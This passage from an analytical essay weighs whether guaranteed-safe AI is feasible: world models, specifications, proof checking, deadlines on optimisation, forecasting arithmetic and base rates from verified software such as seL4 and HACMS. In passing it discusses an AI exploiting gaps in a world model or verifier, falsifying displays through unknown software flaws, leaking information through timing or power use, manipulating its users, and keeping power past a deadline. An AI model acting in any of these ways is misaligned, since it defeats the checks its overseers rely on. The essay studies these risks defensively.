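Dalrymple's supporters thought the world model was possible because people had already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and AI would soon be able to write similar programs quickly. They thought extracting the useful knowledge from some 2 million scientific papers would be only somewhat harder. Dalrymple thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly 5 billion dollars to build.

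His later description makes that doubtful. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists, with AI assistance, would audit the formal versions of what science knows. If each scientist costs $150,000 a year and the audit takes three years, ten thousand scientists would cost $4.5 billion, about as much as the collider, and a hundred thousand would cost $45 billion. So the comparison can hold at the low end of his range, if AI does most of the work, but it is far off at the high end. Computing would add to the cost, because the 2022 plan trains an AI against the model, which must therefore run fast enough for training.

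The objection that nobody could build a sufficiently accurate world model, however much they spent, is more damaging than the objection that one would be expensive, because an expensive model might still be worth having.

### Quantum chemistry and the layers above it

The world model in the 2022 plan has several layers, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to everyday objects at the top. A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry thought this hopeless. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and such simulations still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. A superintelligent AI might also design something that works through a small effect that the usual approximations leave out. The world model would then have to be at least as good as the AI's own understanding.

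Proponents reply that engineers rarely need the bottom layer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The developers modelled it as three imaginary springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. However, the paper acknowledges that nobody has proved how far the springs can depart from real rubber.

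This gap matters because a guarantee needs an error bound. Some proponents believe that physics can supply one, because physicists know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter and what each simplification omits. A sceptic answered that models at different levels of detail don't connect so neatly in practice. Engineers use one set of simplifications for optical fibre and another for friction, and they take many of their higher-level models directly from measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under high pressure.

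Both sides can be right about the physics. A model based on measurements is good enough for designing a bridge, and its error bound is trustworthy within the measured range. But when a powerful optimiser searches for unusual designs, the best ones may lie outside that range, where the error bound may not hold.

### Dickson's case against guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the fullest statement of the sceptical view. He starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about landing on Mars. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

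Dickson then considers what it would take to prove that the products of a machine that makes DNA to order are harmless. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over several years. In 2022 a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single stripped-down cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation don't exist either. A multi-year effort at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

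He doesn't expect AI to make the approach workable in time. He accepts that it will help with proving theorems, but the hard part is the modelling that comes first. An AI as good as a human expert would only add labour to problems that experts have already worked on for millions of hours, and by the time a much better AI exists, the danger will already be here. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine also can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, because checking would take intensive physical inspection.

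Proponents have answered most of this. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote the 2023 paper with Tegmark, describes a biosafety board that approves a list of DNA sequences and a machine that provably makes nothing else. He says they never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. This is far easier than simulating a body and answers Dickson's example well, but it does so by taking biology out of the world model. People still have to decide which sequences are safe, and building such a machine would count as success at level 1.

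The main text of the reply is more ambitious. It argues that a verifier could show that a virus can't infect anyone by pairing each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether the pair would let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another: inserting the sequence directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A forecaster should therefore give "no virus enters a cell" a much higher probability than "no sequence does harm".

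The reply proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, supported by tamper-resistant hardware. This would reduce the need for inspections, but it adds trustworthy hardware to the things that must work.

Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misread the 2024 paper, in which the guarantee is a bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. Dickson had partly anticipated this by pointing out that even a 1% bound is of little use for a DNA machine. He added in the discussion that a 50% guarantee would probably need almost as much modelling as a near-certain one. This isn't true in general. On the island, a third running generator cut the daily risk of a blackout from 38% to 0.72% without any improvement in the model. Dickson's claim is more plausible when an adversary is looking for the one case where the model is wrong, as with most of the threats he cares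 about.

### Bounds in place of simulation

In 2026 Dalrymple gave a more general answer to the argument from simulation, telling The Cognitive Revolution that a world model is "not a simulator". It might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it won't predict the weather 15 years ahead. For some physical systems, the proof could rely on the system's limited energy, which makes a fluctuation above a certain size extremely improbable, whatever the individual atoms do. For larger systems, the prover would use "assume-guarantee reasoning", which establishes that each part behaves well as long as its neighbours do, and then combines the results.

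Checking is often easier than calculating, too. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, are very hard to solve, but a simple program can measure how far a neural network's proposed solution departs from them. No one needs to understand how the network works, because the proof relies only on the equations and the measured error.

Dalrymple's deeper reason for optimism is that good scientific theories have turned out to be short. He expects the best engineering designs and their safety proofs to be too complicated for anyone to follow, but he expects the underlying assumptions to be just simple enough for the scientific community as a whole to understand.

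Critics had some reason to think of simulation. The 2022 outline includes a "verified simulator" that plays out ways a plan could go wrong, and the supporters' comparison with Flight Simulator suggested the same thing. But the outline already relied on ranges of possible worlds instead of exact prediction, so Dickson's figures about cells and brains refute only a more demanding project than the one it describes.

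The remaining problem is that a model can be correct but too cautious to be useful. This could easily happen on the island if the engineers, unsure about future demand, raised the model's ceiling from 100 megawatts to 150. In the worst case, all three generators would then be needed, and a single breakdown would cause a blackout. Even the best possible controller would have a worst-case blackout risk of 1 − 0.99⁷², or 52% a day, so none would meet the 1% limit. The model would still be true and the proof valid, but the island would have no guaranteed controller, even though demand may never have exceeded 90 megawatts.

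An early reader of Dalrymple's outline pressed this point with the task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, and doing nothing else of consequence. The set of possible worlds has to be wide enough to include one in which an AI's hidden trick comes to light, but narrow enough that an honest plan succeeds in every one of them. The reader thought that much of the difficulty of Dalrymple's plan lay in that requirement, and that if it can be met, someone should be able to show this in a tiny example. Dalrymple agreed that such an example should be possible and said it was on his list.

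### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Computers bring the same problem into almost every world model. One commenter asked for a seemingly very modest guarantee, that a screen truthfully shows which program a computer is running. An AI could falsify the display using a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. To rule this out, either the world model has to include every such flaw, or engineers have to verify all the machine's software and hardware. The commenter doubted that this could be done for the price of a collider.

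A defender of the plan suggested that the verifier reject any action that might exploit a flaw in the computer, which avoids the impossible task of proving that the computer has none. During training, the AI would lose reward for proposing such actions, so it would learn to choose simpler ones that are easier to check. The approach then depends on how often the verifier rejects safe actions. If it rejects nearly everything, the AI is safe but useless, and the commenter saw no prospect of keeping these false alarms low enough to compete with ordinary software.

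Other people's machines are even harder to account for. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet and happen to trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To exclude this, the proof would need an accurate description of every system the program could reach. Omohundro proposes that engineers design new systems so that proof is possible, with AI writing the code and the proofs together, instead of trying to verify existing software.

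The guarantee is plausible for a new, closed system with verified components, but implausible for an AI that acts freely on today's internet. Even in the closed system, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the physical hardware, since an attack like rowhammer can change memory without any bug in the code. A broad guarantee would also require rebuilding much of the world's software, a step the four hypotheses don't list.

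### A specification that excludes catastrophe

Deontic sufficiency takes its name from the branch of ethics that deals with duties and prohibitions. Dalrymple doesn't want to formalise everything that people value. He gives the example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He hopes that similar limits exist for catastrophes, and was encouraged by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's attempts to formalise the boundaries that separate a living thing, or a group, from its surroundings. He also points to law, where increasingly formal definitions of forbidden acts have helped to reduce harm even though no legal code captures all of morality.

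The decibel limit works because doctors already know how sound damages ears. With a new technology, people may not know which quantity to limit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that safety in an open world "cannot be proved" because it would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. Misinformation, for example, is hard to specify. As Dickson observes, a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a specification can't simply forbid false statements.

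In their reply to critics, proponents accept part of this and give up on safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of harm. For each other use, they would write a separate specification and treat the task as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding certain states. AI tools would look for gaps in the specification by generating outcomes that satisfy it but that people would hate.

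Human psychology remains a problem even when the AI has a narrow use, because somebody has to read its output. A commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of the ways an AI might manipulate a person. Another suggested limiting how much information the AI conveys. On Dalrymple's tasks with unique solutions, each answer or refusal conveys at most one bit, and people could stop after a fixed number of bits. But nobody knows what number is safe, and the AI could leak more information through its response time or electricity use.

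Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the sceptic who bet against the lock, finds the whole exchange frustrating. In his comment on the reply, he complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are important, though he notes that these are often different advocates. His complaint is a fair warning to forecasters, because deontic sufficiency could easily deserve 90% for a power grid and 10% for an AI that deals with the public, and an estimate for success level 3 can't use the 90% figure.

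### Finding and checking the proof

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool used by about a million programmers, supports formal methods in general but thinks their proponents over-claim. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the internal numbers of an AI model are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact simplifies the mathematics, but it makes the conclusions irrelevant because rounding errors cause real bugs.

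Proponents largely agree about big models, so they designed the approach to never need a theorem about the large model itself. The gatekeeper checks proofs only about what the large model produces, which is ordinary software, perhaps with a few small neural networks that each do one job.

This reply seems to me successful as far as it goes — but it leaves two difficulties. 

The AI has to find a solution that is both good and provable, and many good solutions may have no proof of manageable length. As it searches, the AI is also, in effect, looking for weaknesses in the theorem it has to satisfy. If the world model contains a mistake that a dangerous plan could exploit, a strong optimiser is more likely than a human engineer to find that plan.

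Tegmark's 2025 figures show that AI systems have become much better at formal proof since Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson set out their objections. This progress makes it more likely that model-checking is feasible, but barely changes the probability of the other hypotheses. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model and a verifier haven't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to show that the model matches the world.

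### Work with a deadline

Time-bounded optimisation has attracted the least argument. It rewards an AI only for what happens before a fixed date and penalises activity after it, so the AI has no reason to hold on to power beyond the deadline. Dalrymple's supporters call this a shutdown timer, which is easier to build than a shutdown button because the AI gains nothing by disabling it.

A deadline removes a motive but doesn't undo side effects, because a factory or a piece of software that the AI set up before the deadline may keep running long afterwards. davidad imagined that the founding coalition might set the period at some number of decades, to leave time for a more lasting solution, but Dickson expects guarantees to hold only roughly and "over short periods of time". The island illustrates his worry, since the guaranteed probability that its model holds throughout falls from 42% after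 one year to below 0.02% after ten.

Proponents would handle this by verifying the system again at short intervals, with the monitor and the backup controller in reserve. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model gives people good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But he is right that safety then depends partly on the monitor, so an estimate of success has to include how often the monitor will detect a problem in time.

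### What a robot factory would need

The robot factory that one commenter found implausible is a useful test because it requires all four hypotheses to hold. The world model would have to cover the machines, the materials, the control software and the people on the factory floor. That is difficult, but factories are controlled environments, and engineers already model most of their parts. The specification is harder because a robot keeps acting after it leaves the building. It can lift things, receive new software and work with other robots. A proof that the factory is safe therefore has to establish limits on what the robots may do later, in places the factory's model doesn't describe.

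Dalrymple's mask factory avoids nearly all of this. A mask can't receive new software, so the proof doesn't have to cover what happens after the masks leave the factory. The proof also doesn't need a theory of what other products, such as drones, might do in the world. The two examples differ mainly in the specification and in how much of the world the world model has to cover, so someone could consistently give the mask factory a 60% chance of success and the robot factory 5%.

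Part of the original dispute was about AI capabilities in general rather than proofs. The commenter recalled being very doubtful, and Dalrymple more hopeful, that AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year without human help at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. A forecaster who expects less of AI in general will also give lower odds to guaranteed-safe AI, even with no special objection to formal methods.

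### Multiplying the steps

The product rule gives the chance that several things all happen:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The four hypotheses become five steps because scientific sufficiency contains two separate claims, that the world model can be accurate and that it can be affordable.

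Suppose a proponent gives each of five steps a 75% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones succeed, and a sceptic gives each 25%. The proponent's overall estimate is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, and the sceptic's is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. They differ by a factor of three on each step, which is an ordinary disagreement between informed people, but by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over all five. If they came to agree on one step, a factor of 81 would remain.

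The proponent in this example thinks that each step will probably succeed but that the plan as a whole will probably fail. Reading Dalrymple's "quite plausible" as 70% again, this time for each of his four hypotheses, also gives a 24% chance that all four hold, if they are independent. This estimate covers only the technical side, not whether governments and companies would cooperate.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

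The product rule is exact, so mistakes come from the probabilities people put into it. The most common mistake is to estimate each step's probability on its own, instead of assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Several of the steps depend on how good AI becomes at formal modelling. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it becomes very good. If it does, each of the five steps has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Judged alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 3%. The correct answer is

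0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%,

almost ten times as much. The first success is strong evidence that AI has become good at modelling, so the second step deserves 82% and the later ones nearly 90%.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the estimate, because making one step easier can make another harder. A more detailed world model is more likely to be accurate but harder to check. A stricter specification excludes more disasters but leaves fewer useful plans. Someone who imagines an easy version of each of the five steps may overestimate the chance that all of them succeed, because those versions may be incompatible.

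If each of the five steps has a 75% chance of success on its own, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 75%, depending on how the steps are related. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 24%, which assumes the steps are independent. An estimate that lists the five probabilities without mentioning dependence is therefore incomplete.

### Routes that the list leaves out

An estimate built from a list of required steps will also be too low if some of the steps aren't necessary. For example, Bengio's guardrail doesn't need one agreed world model. An approved list of DNA sequences doesn't need a model of biology, and a backup controller removes the need to prove that the main controller is safe for long periods.

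Alternative routes through the steps can greatly raise a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan has five steps and the planned route through each has a 30% chance of working, so the whole plan has a 0.2% chance. If every step has a second, independent route that also has a 30% chance, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and the whole plan with probability 3.5%, about 14 times as high. Real alternatives are seldom independent, so the gain would usually be smaller.

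The second route also has to produce the same outcome. The approved list makes a DNA machine safer, but it doesn't help anyone build a household robot. A forecaster who counts the list as an alternative route to success level 3 is estimating the probability of a different event without saying so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who wants to show that an event is unlikely can divide it into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny number. People seldom give any stage 98%, and they tend to overlook both dependence between stages and other routes to the same outcome. In the best-known example, the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and reached about 2%, but Trump won the nomination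 the next year.

One unlikely event can't show that the method is wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. If a plan needs five things, its chance of success can't exceed that of the least likely one, whether or not anyone lists them. The practical answer to Yudkowsky's charge is to also estimate the chance of the whole event directly, and to investigate if the two figures differ widely.

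*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, includes a small test of this kind. It concerns the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but the structure is the same. The author asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps and of the whole. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into steps lowered the estimate, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both questions in one survey, though, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

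### When the mean and the median part

So far each step has had a single probability. Most people are unsure what that probability should be, and this uncertainty has a surprising effect when several steps are combined.

Someone who can't decide between the proponent and the sceptic might think, for each of the five steps separately, that the right figure is equally likely to be 75% or 25%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average for the whole plan is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But in 26 of the 32 equally likely combinations of high and low figures, the product is below 3.1%. The median is between 0.9% and 2.6%. The six combinations with the high figure for at least four steps pull the average up.

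*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* builds its main argument on this effect. Although its survey answers multiply to 18.7%, it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, and it warns that "means are misleading". The warning is useful for someone who wants to know which kind of world they probably live in, but it is bad advice for someone placing a bet. If they are unsure between several figures for the probability of an event, the probability they should use is the average of those figures, weighted by how likely each is.

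Dependence between the steps matters here as well. Suppose the undecided person thinks that one side is right about every step but doesn't know which side. Their estimate is then the average of 24% and 0.1%, about 12%, which is nearly four times the 3.1% they reached by doubting each step separately. Informed outsiders may think more like this, since the disputes about the various steps keep returning to the same question.

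### The step that divides the two sides

That question concerns the world model. The first three of Dickson's five challenges are about modelling the world and measuring its starting conditions. The fourth is about whether AI can help with this soon enough, though he concedes that it will help with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the 2024 framework moves the difficulty into the world model. The commenter who proposed the robot factory also had doubts about the cost of checking and the politics, but began with whether the science was sufficient.

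Proponents see the difficulty in much the same place. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats the use of AI to build formal models faster as a key point of disagreement. It proposes assistants that suggest parts of a model and generate surprising consequences, while human experts make the final decisions. In the comments, a researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI describes the proofs as straightforward engineering and expects the remaining errors to be mismatches between the model and the world, or between the specification and what people want.

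Both sides accept that exact models of the world are impossible and that very loose ones are easy to build. They disagree about whether a model can be loose enough to include everything that will happen and still tight enough for a useful system to pass verification. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". Dalrymple thinks science already has the right theories for power grids, supply chains and drug manufacturing, and that people mainly need to put them into a form computers can use.

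If most of the disagreement lies in this one step, the overall gap is smaller than the uniform example suggests. Suppose the proponent puts the probability of an accurate and usable world model at 75%, the sceptic puts it at 5%, and both give each of the other four steps a 60% chance once the model exists. Their overall estimates are 9.7% and 0.6%, a factor of 15 apart. A convincing demonstration of such a model would raise both estimates to 13%.

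Nobody has produced that demonstration. In July 2026, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that ARIA's work on world modelling had so far been mostly theory. A thesis of several hundred pages was due in September, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027.

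## Estimates drawn from past projects

Someone who estimates a plan step by step has to guess at steps that nobody has attempted. They can avoid some of this guessing by counting how often similar past projects succeeded. The share of successes in this group, or reference class, is called the base rate. It gives a first estimate, which they can then raise or lower based on the details of the new project.

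The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often illustrated the method with a project of his own. In the 1970s he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook on decision making, and each wrote down how long they thought it would take. Their estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years, and the schools never used it.

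Kahneman's team had an obvious reference class, but guaranteed-safe AI has several. A project to verify a learned controller for a power grid involves both verifying software and proving something about a neural network. It may also be part of an ambitious public research programme, and it requires people to write down what they know in formal language. Each description puts the project in a different class with a different record. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Counting past successes can't solve it, because the forecaster must first choose which projects to count.

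### Kernels and compilers with proofs

Proponents mostly cite verified software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that DARPA, the US defence research agency, proved a decade ago that formally verified software can be "meaningfully secure". He is referring to the HACMS programme, whose leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Ammann cites the same programme as evidence that ARIA's cybersecurity work is possible in principle.

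Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recall in *The HACMS program* that two earlier projects gave DARPA the confidence to pay for HACMS. One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It has full control of the machine, so any bug in it can do unlimited damage. An Australian team wrote a formal specification of how the kernel should behave and proved that its C code meets it. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) put the effort of writing the kernel at 2.2 person-years and of proving it correct at 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools. The team expected a similar kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof.

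When the team first completed the proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines and also covered security properties and the compiled machine code. The team still had to assume that the hardware, start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and cache management were correct.

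The faults turned out to be in those assumptions. On its website, the seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The developers are reporting on their own work, but outsiders found a similar pattern in the second project, CompCert.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into processor instructions, with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy built the first version in about three person-years. John Regehr and his colleagues tested many C compilers with randomly generated programs and had reported 325 bugs by 2011. A few were in CompCert, but only in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. They found no errors in the verified part in about six years of processor time. According to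 the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years of work by 2018, and its industrial users included Airbus. Its developers released version 3.16 in September 2025 (CompCert, 2025).

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 code, 480,000 proof | 13, without the general tools |
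| CompCert compiler | 42,000 combined | 3 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 combined | Under 5 |
| certiKOS hypervisor (runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 code, 18,500 proof | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 code, 14,400 proof | Not reported |
| RockSalt sandbox for browser code | 100 code, 10,000 proof | Under 2 |
| Nucleus memory manager | 6,000 combined | 0.75 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 combined | 0.5 |

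All eight are small. Fisher and colleagues thought in 2017 that the strongest methods could handle programs of around 100,000 lines. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has about 40 million. Proof effort has tended to grow faster than the code, but even if it grew only in proportion to length, verifying Linux at the seL4 team's improved rate would take 24,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so this would have occupied all of them for about five years.

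Weaker guarantees scale much better. Facebook's tool Infer checks millions of lines a day, but only for a few kinds of error, such as using a pointer that points to nothing. A forecaster who says that verification "works" therefore has to specify how strong a property it can prove and for how much code.

### HACMS and its red team

HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017 and put verified components into real vehicles. A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks with each vehicle's documents and source code and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could disconnect a quadcopter from its operator in flight and fly it themselves. Researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked again after each phase.

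In the first phase, the quadcopter received about 80,000 lines of new code. The researchers proved that attacks on its memory could not work, that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked credentials, and that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the quadcopter. Six weeks of attacks failed. The second phase was harder to defend because an unverified camera program now shared a computer with critical software, though seL4 kept the two apart. The red team got full administrator access to the camera's side and destroyed the camera program in flight, but could not affect anything else.

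The same approach worked on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, describes an attack on the helicopter in flight and says the two test pilots on board noticed nothing. DARPA adds that nobody has successfully hacked the system.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less favourable. The testers credit the researchers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but also list remaining vulnerabilities. One aircraft could stray outside its "geofence", the boundary set for it, because the specification did not match what people wanted. The testers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its developers had modelled its braking poorly. Other weaknesses were in communications, which the programme had largely excluded, or arose when users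 misunderstood what a tool guaranteed.

DARPA's claim and Draper's findings are compatible, since a vehicle can hit an obstacle without anyone breaking into its flight computer. But the geofence error was in the specification and the braking error was in the world model. Both occurred in machines that engineers understand well, after years of work by specialists.

The first class therefore provides evidence mainly about success level 1. HACMS came close to level 2 because its software ran on real vehicles. But it did not involve a learned controller or establish a bound on the probability of failure, and it assumed that the hardware was correct.

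### What eight successes are worth

All eight systems in the table worked, which gives a base rate of 100%. Nobody should conclude that the next verification project is certain to succeed. The usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every project in the class has the same unknown chance p of success and that, before any evidence, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is the average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

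∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Eight successes in eight attempts give 9/10, or 90%. Someone who counts only seL4, CompCert and HACMS gets 4/5, or 80%.

The rule corrects for a small sample but not for a biased one. Fisher and colleagues took their figures from published papers about finished systems, and teams that give up on a proof seldom publish. If 24 other teams tried and gave up, the record is 8 successes in 32 attempts, and the estimate falls to 9/34, or 26%. No one knows the real number of abandoned attempts. HACMS is also a selected case. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, DARPA chose it in 2023 as its most impactful programme ten years on, so it can show what such a programme can achieve but not how often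 programmes achieve it.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is much harder to verify than a kernel of similar length, because nobody designed its internal steps to be understood. Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a narrow property called local robustness. Given an input that the network classifies correctly, a tool tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of it. For example, a proof could show that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels in an image of a stop sign can't make the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

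Many networks are made of units that either are off or pass on their input unchanged. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Tools avoid checking each combination separately by calculating bounds on the values each unit can take, which often settles the question for many combinations at once. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

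*Reluplex* (2017), an early landmark by Guy Katz and colleagues, proved properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and about 13,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Since 2020 researchers have compared verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its 2022 edition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as each *Reluplex* network had five years earlier. If that trend continued, networks with a trillion parameters would appear in the competition around 2027.

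This extrapolation is worthless as a forecast because the size of a network is a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof. The tasks for the large classifier ranged from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and a proof about one pixel covers a tiny set of inputs and leaves the rest of the network's behaviour unexamined. The EA Crux Project's estimate of 2039 to 2042 is also based on size, and its gap of 20 doublings is unsourced. Neither calculation takes into account the property being proved.

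The competition is a good source of evidence about tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that 8 teams competed in the latest edition, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. All the tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before they saw the final test problems. This second rule prevents teams from tuning a tool to the test, a common way for machine learning results to look better than they are. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the same safeguards for the previous year in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

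But a benchmark success rate covers only problems whose specifications have already been written. Robustness is also a weak property, since a network that mistakes every cyclist for a lamp post is still robust if its answer stays the same however the pixels change. No one has a formal definition of "cyclist" that a tool could use to check the network's answers, and "manipulates its user" would be even harder to define.

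This class is fairly encouraging for success level 2, because a controller for part of a power grid can be a small network and engineers can define a stable voltage. But it contains no successful proof of a theorem about a whole frontier model, which has perhaps a trillion parameters, and sceptics like Hatfield-Dodds cite it for that reason. Proponents can reply that this is the wrong class for their plan because the gatekeeper design never needs such a theorem, though it is the right class for anyone who hopes to verify a language model directly.

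### The record of ARPA-style programmes

Safeguarded AI also belongs to the class of ARPA-style programmes, because its funder, ARIA, follows the model of ARPA (now DARPA). In that model, a programme director has a few years and a large budget to pursue a goal that ordinary funders would consider too risky. Any failure rate for such projects depends on what counts as failure, though people often say that most of them fail.

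The best-documented case is ARPA-E, the US agency that applies the model to energy. A committee of the US National Academies assessed it in 2017, eight years after it was first funded. About half of its completed projects had published results in scientific journals, about a quarter of the supported teams or technologies had attracted further funding, and about 13% had obtained patents. The portfolio's success rate is therefore about 50%, 25% or 13%, depending on the measure. None of these measures shows whether a technology changed how anyone produces or uses energy, which was the agency's purpose and is the closest equivalent of success level 4.

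Programmes and projects also have different base rates. Ammann's programme is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Suppose each project has a 25% chance of success. If the projects were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The actual chance is lower because all eight rely on AI being good at formal proof. Even so, a programme that needs only a few credible demonstrations can easily succeed while most of its projects fail.

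An early end to a project is not a clear sign of failure either. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary AI companies to soon provide many of the same capabilities, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. Someone who counts cancelled work as failed would record this as a failure, but it might instead count as a saving of £18 million if the programme still gets the capabilities it needs.

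This class is therefore useful mainly as a warning against estimates near 100%. It provides almost no evidence about the levels of success, because an energy project and a proof about an AI system have little in common besides how they are funded.

### Writing down what people know

Dalrymple's world model would require thousands of scientists to audit formal versions of existing science, and its natural precedent is Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 as a ten-year project to give computers common sense. His staff wrote everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language, for example that people can't be in two places at once. After four decades and well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained millions of these statements and had some commercial customers, but it had not given computers the general common sense Lenat wanted.

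Mathematicians have done better with similar patience. Since 2017 a largely volunteer community has built Mathlib, a library for the proof language Lean that now holds more than 200,000 theorems. The subject probably made the difference, because mathematicians already agree on what their statements mean, and a computer can check every new theorem against the old ones. A computer can check a rule about people or weather only for contradictions with the other rules, and a set of false rules can be consistent.

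A world model for a power grid is somewhere between mathematics and Cyc. Its equations are as precise as mathematics, but the numbers in them come from measurements, and its description of the customers is more like an entry in Cyc. Two past projects are too few for a base rate, but they suggest that the odds of success fall as a world model includes more of ordinary life, as happens between success levels 2 and 3.

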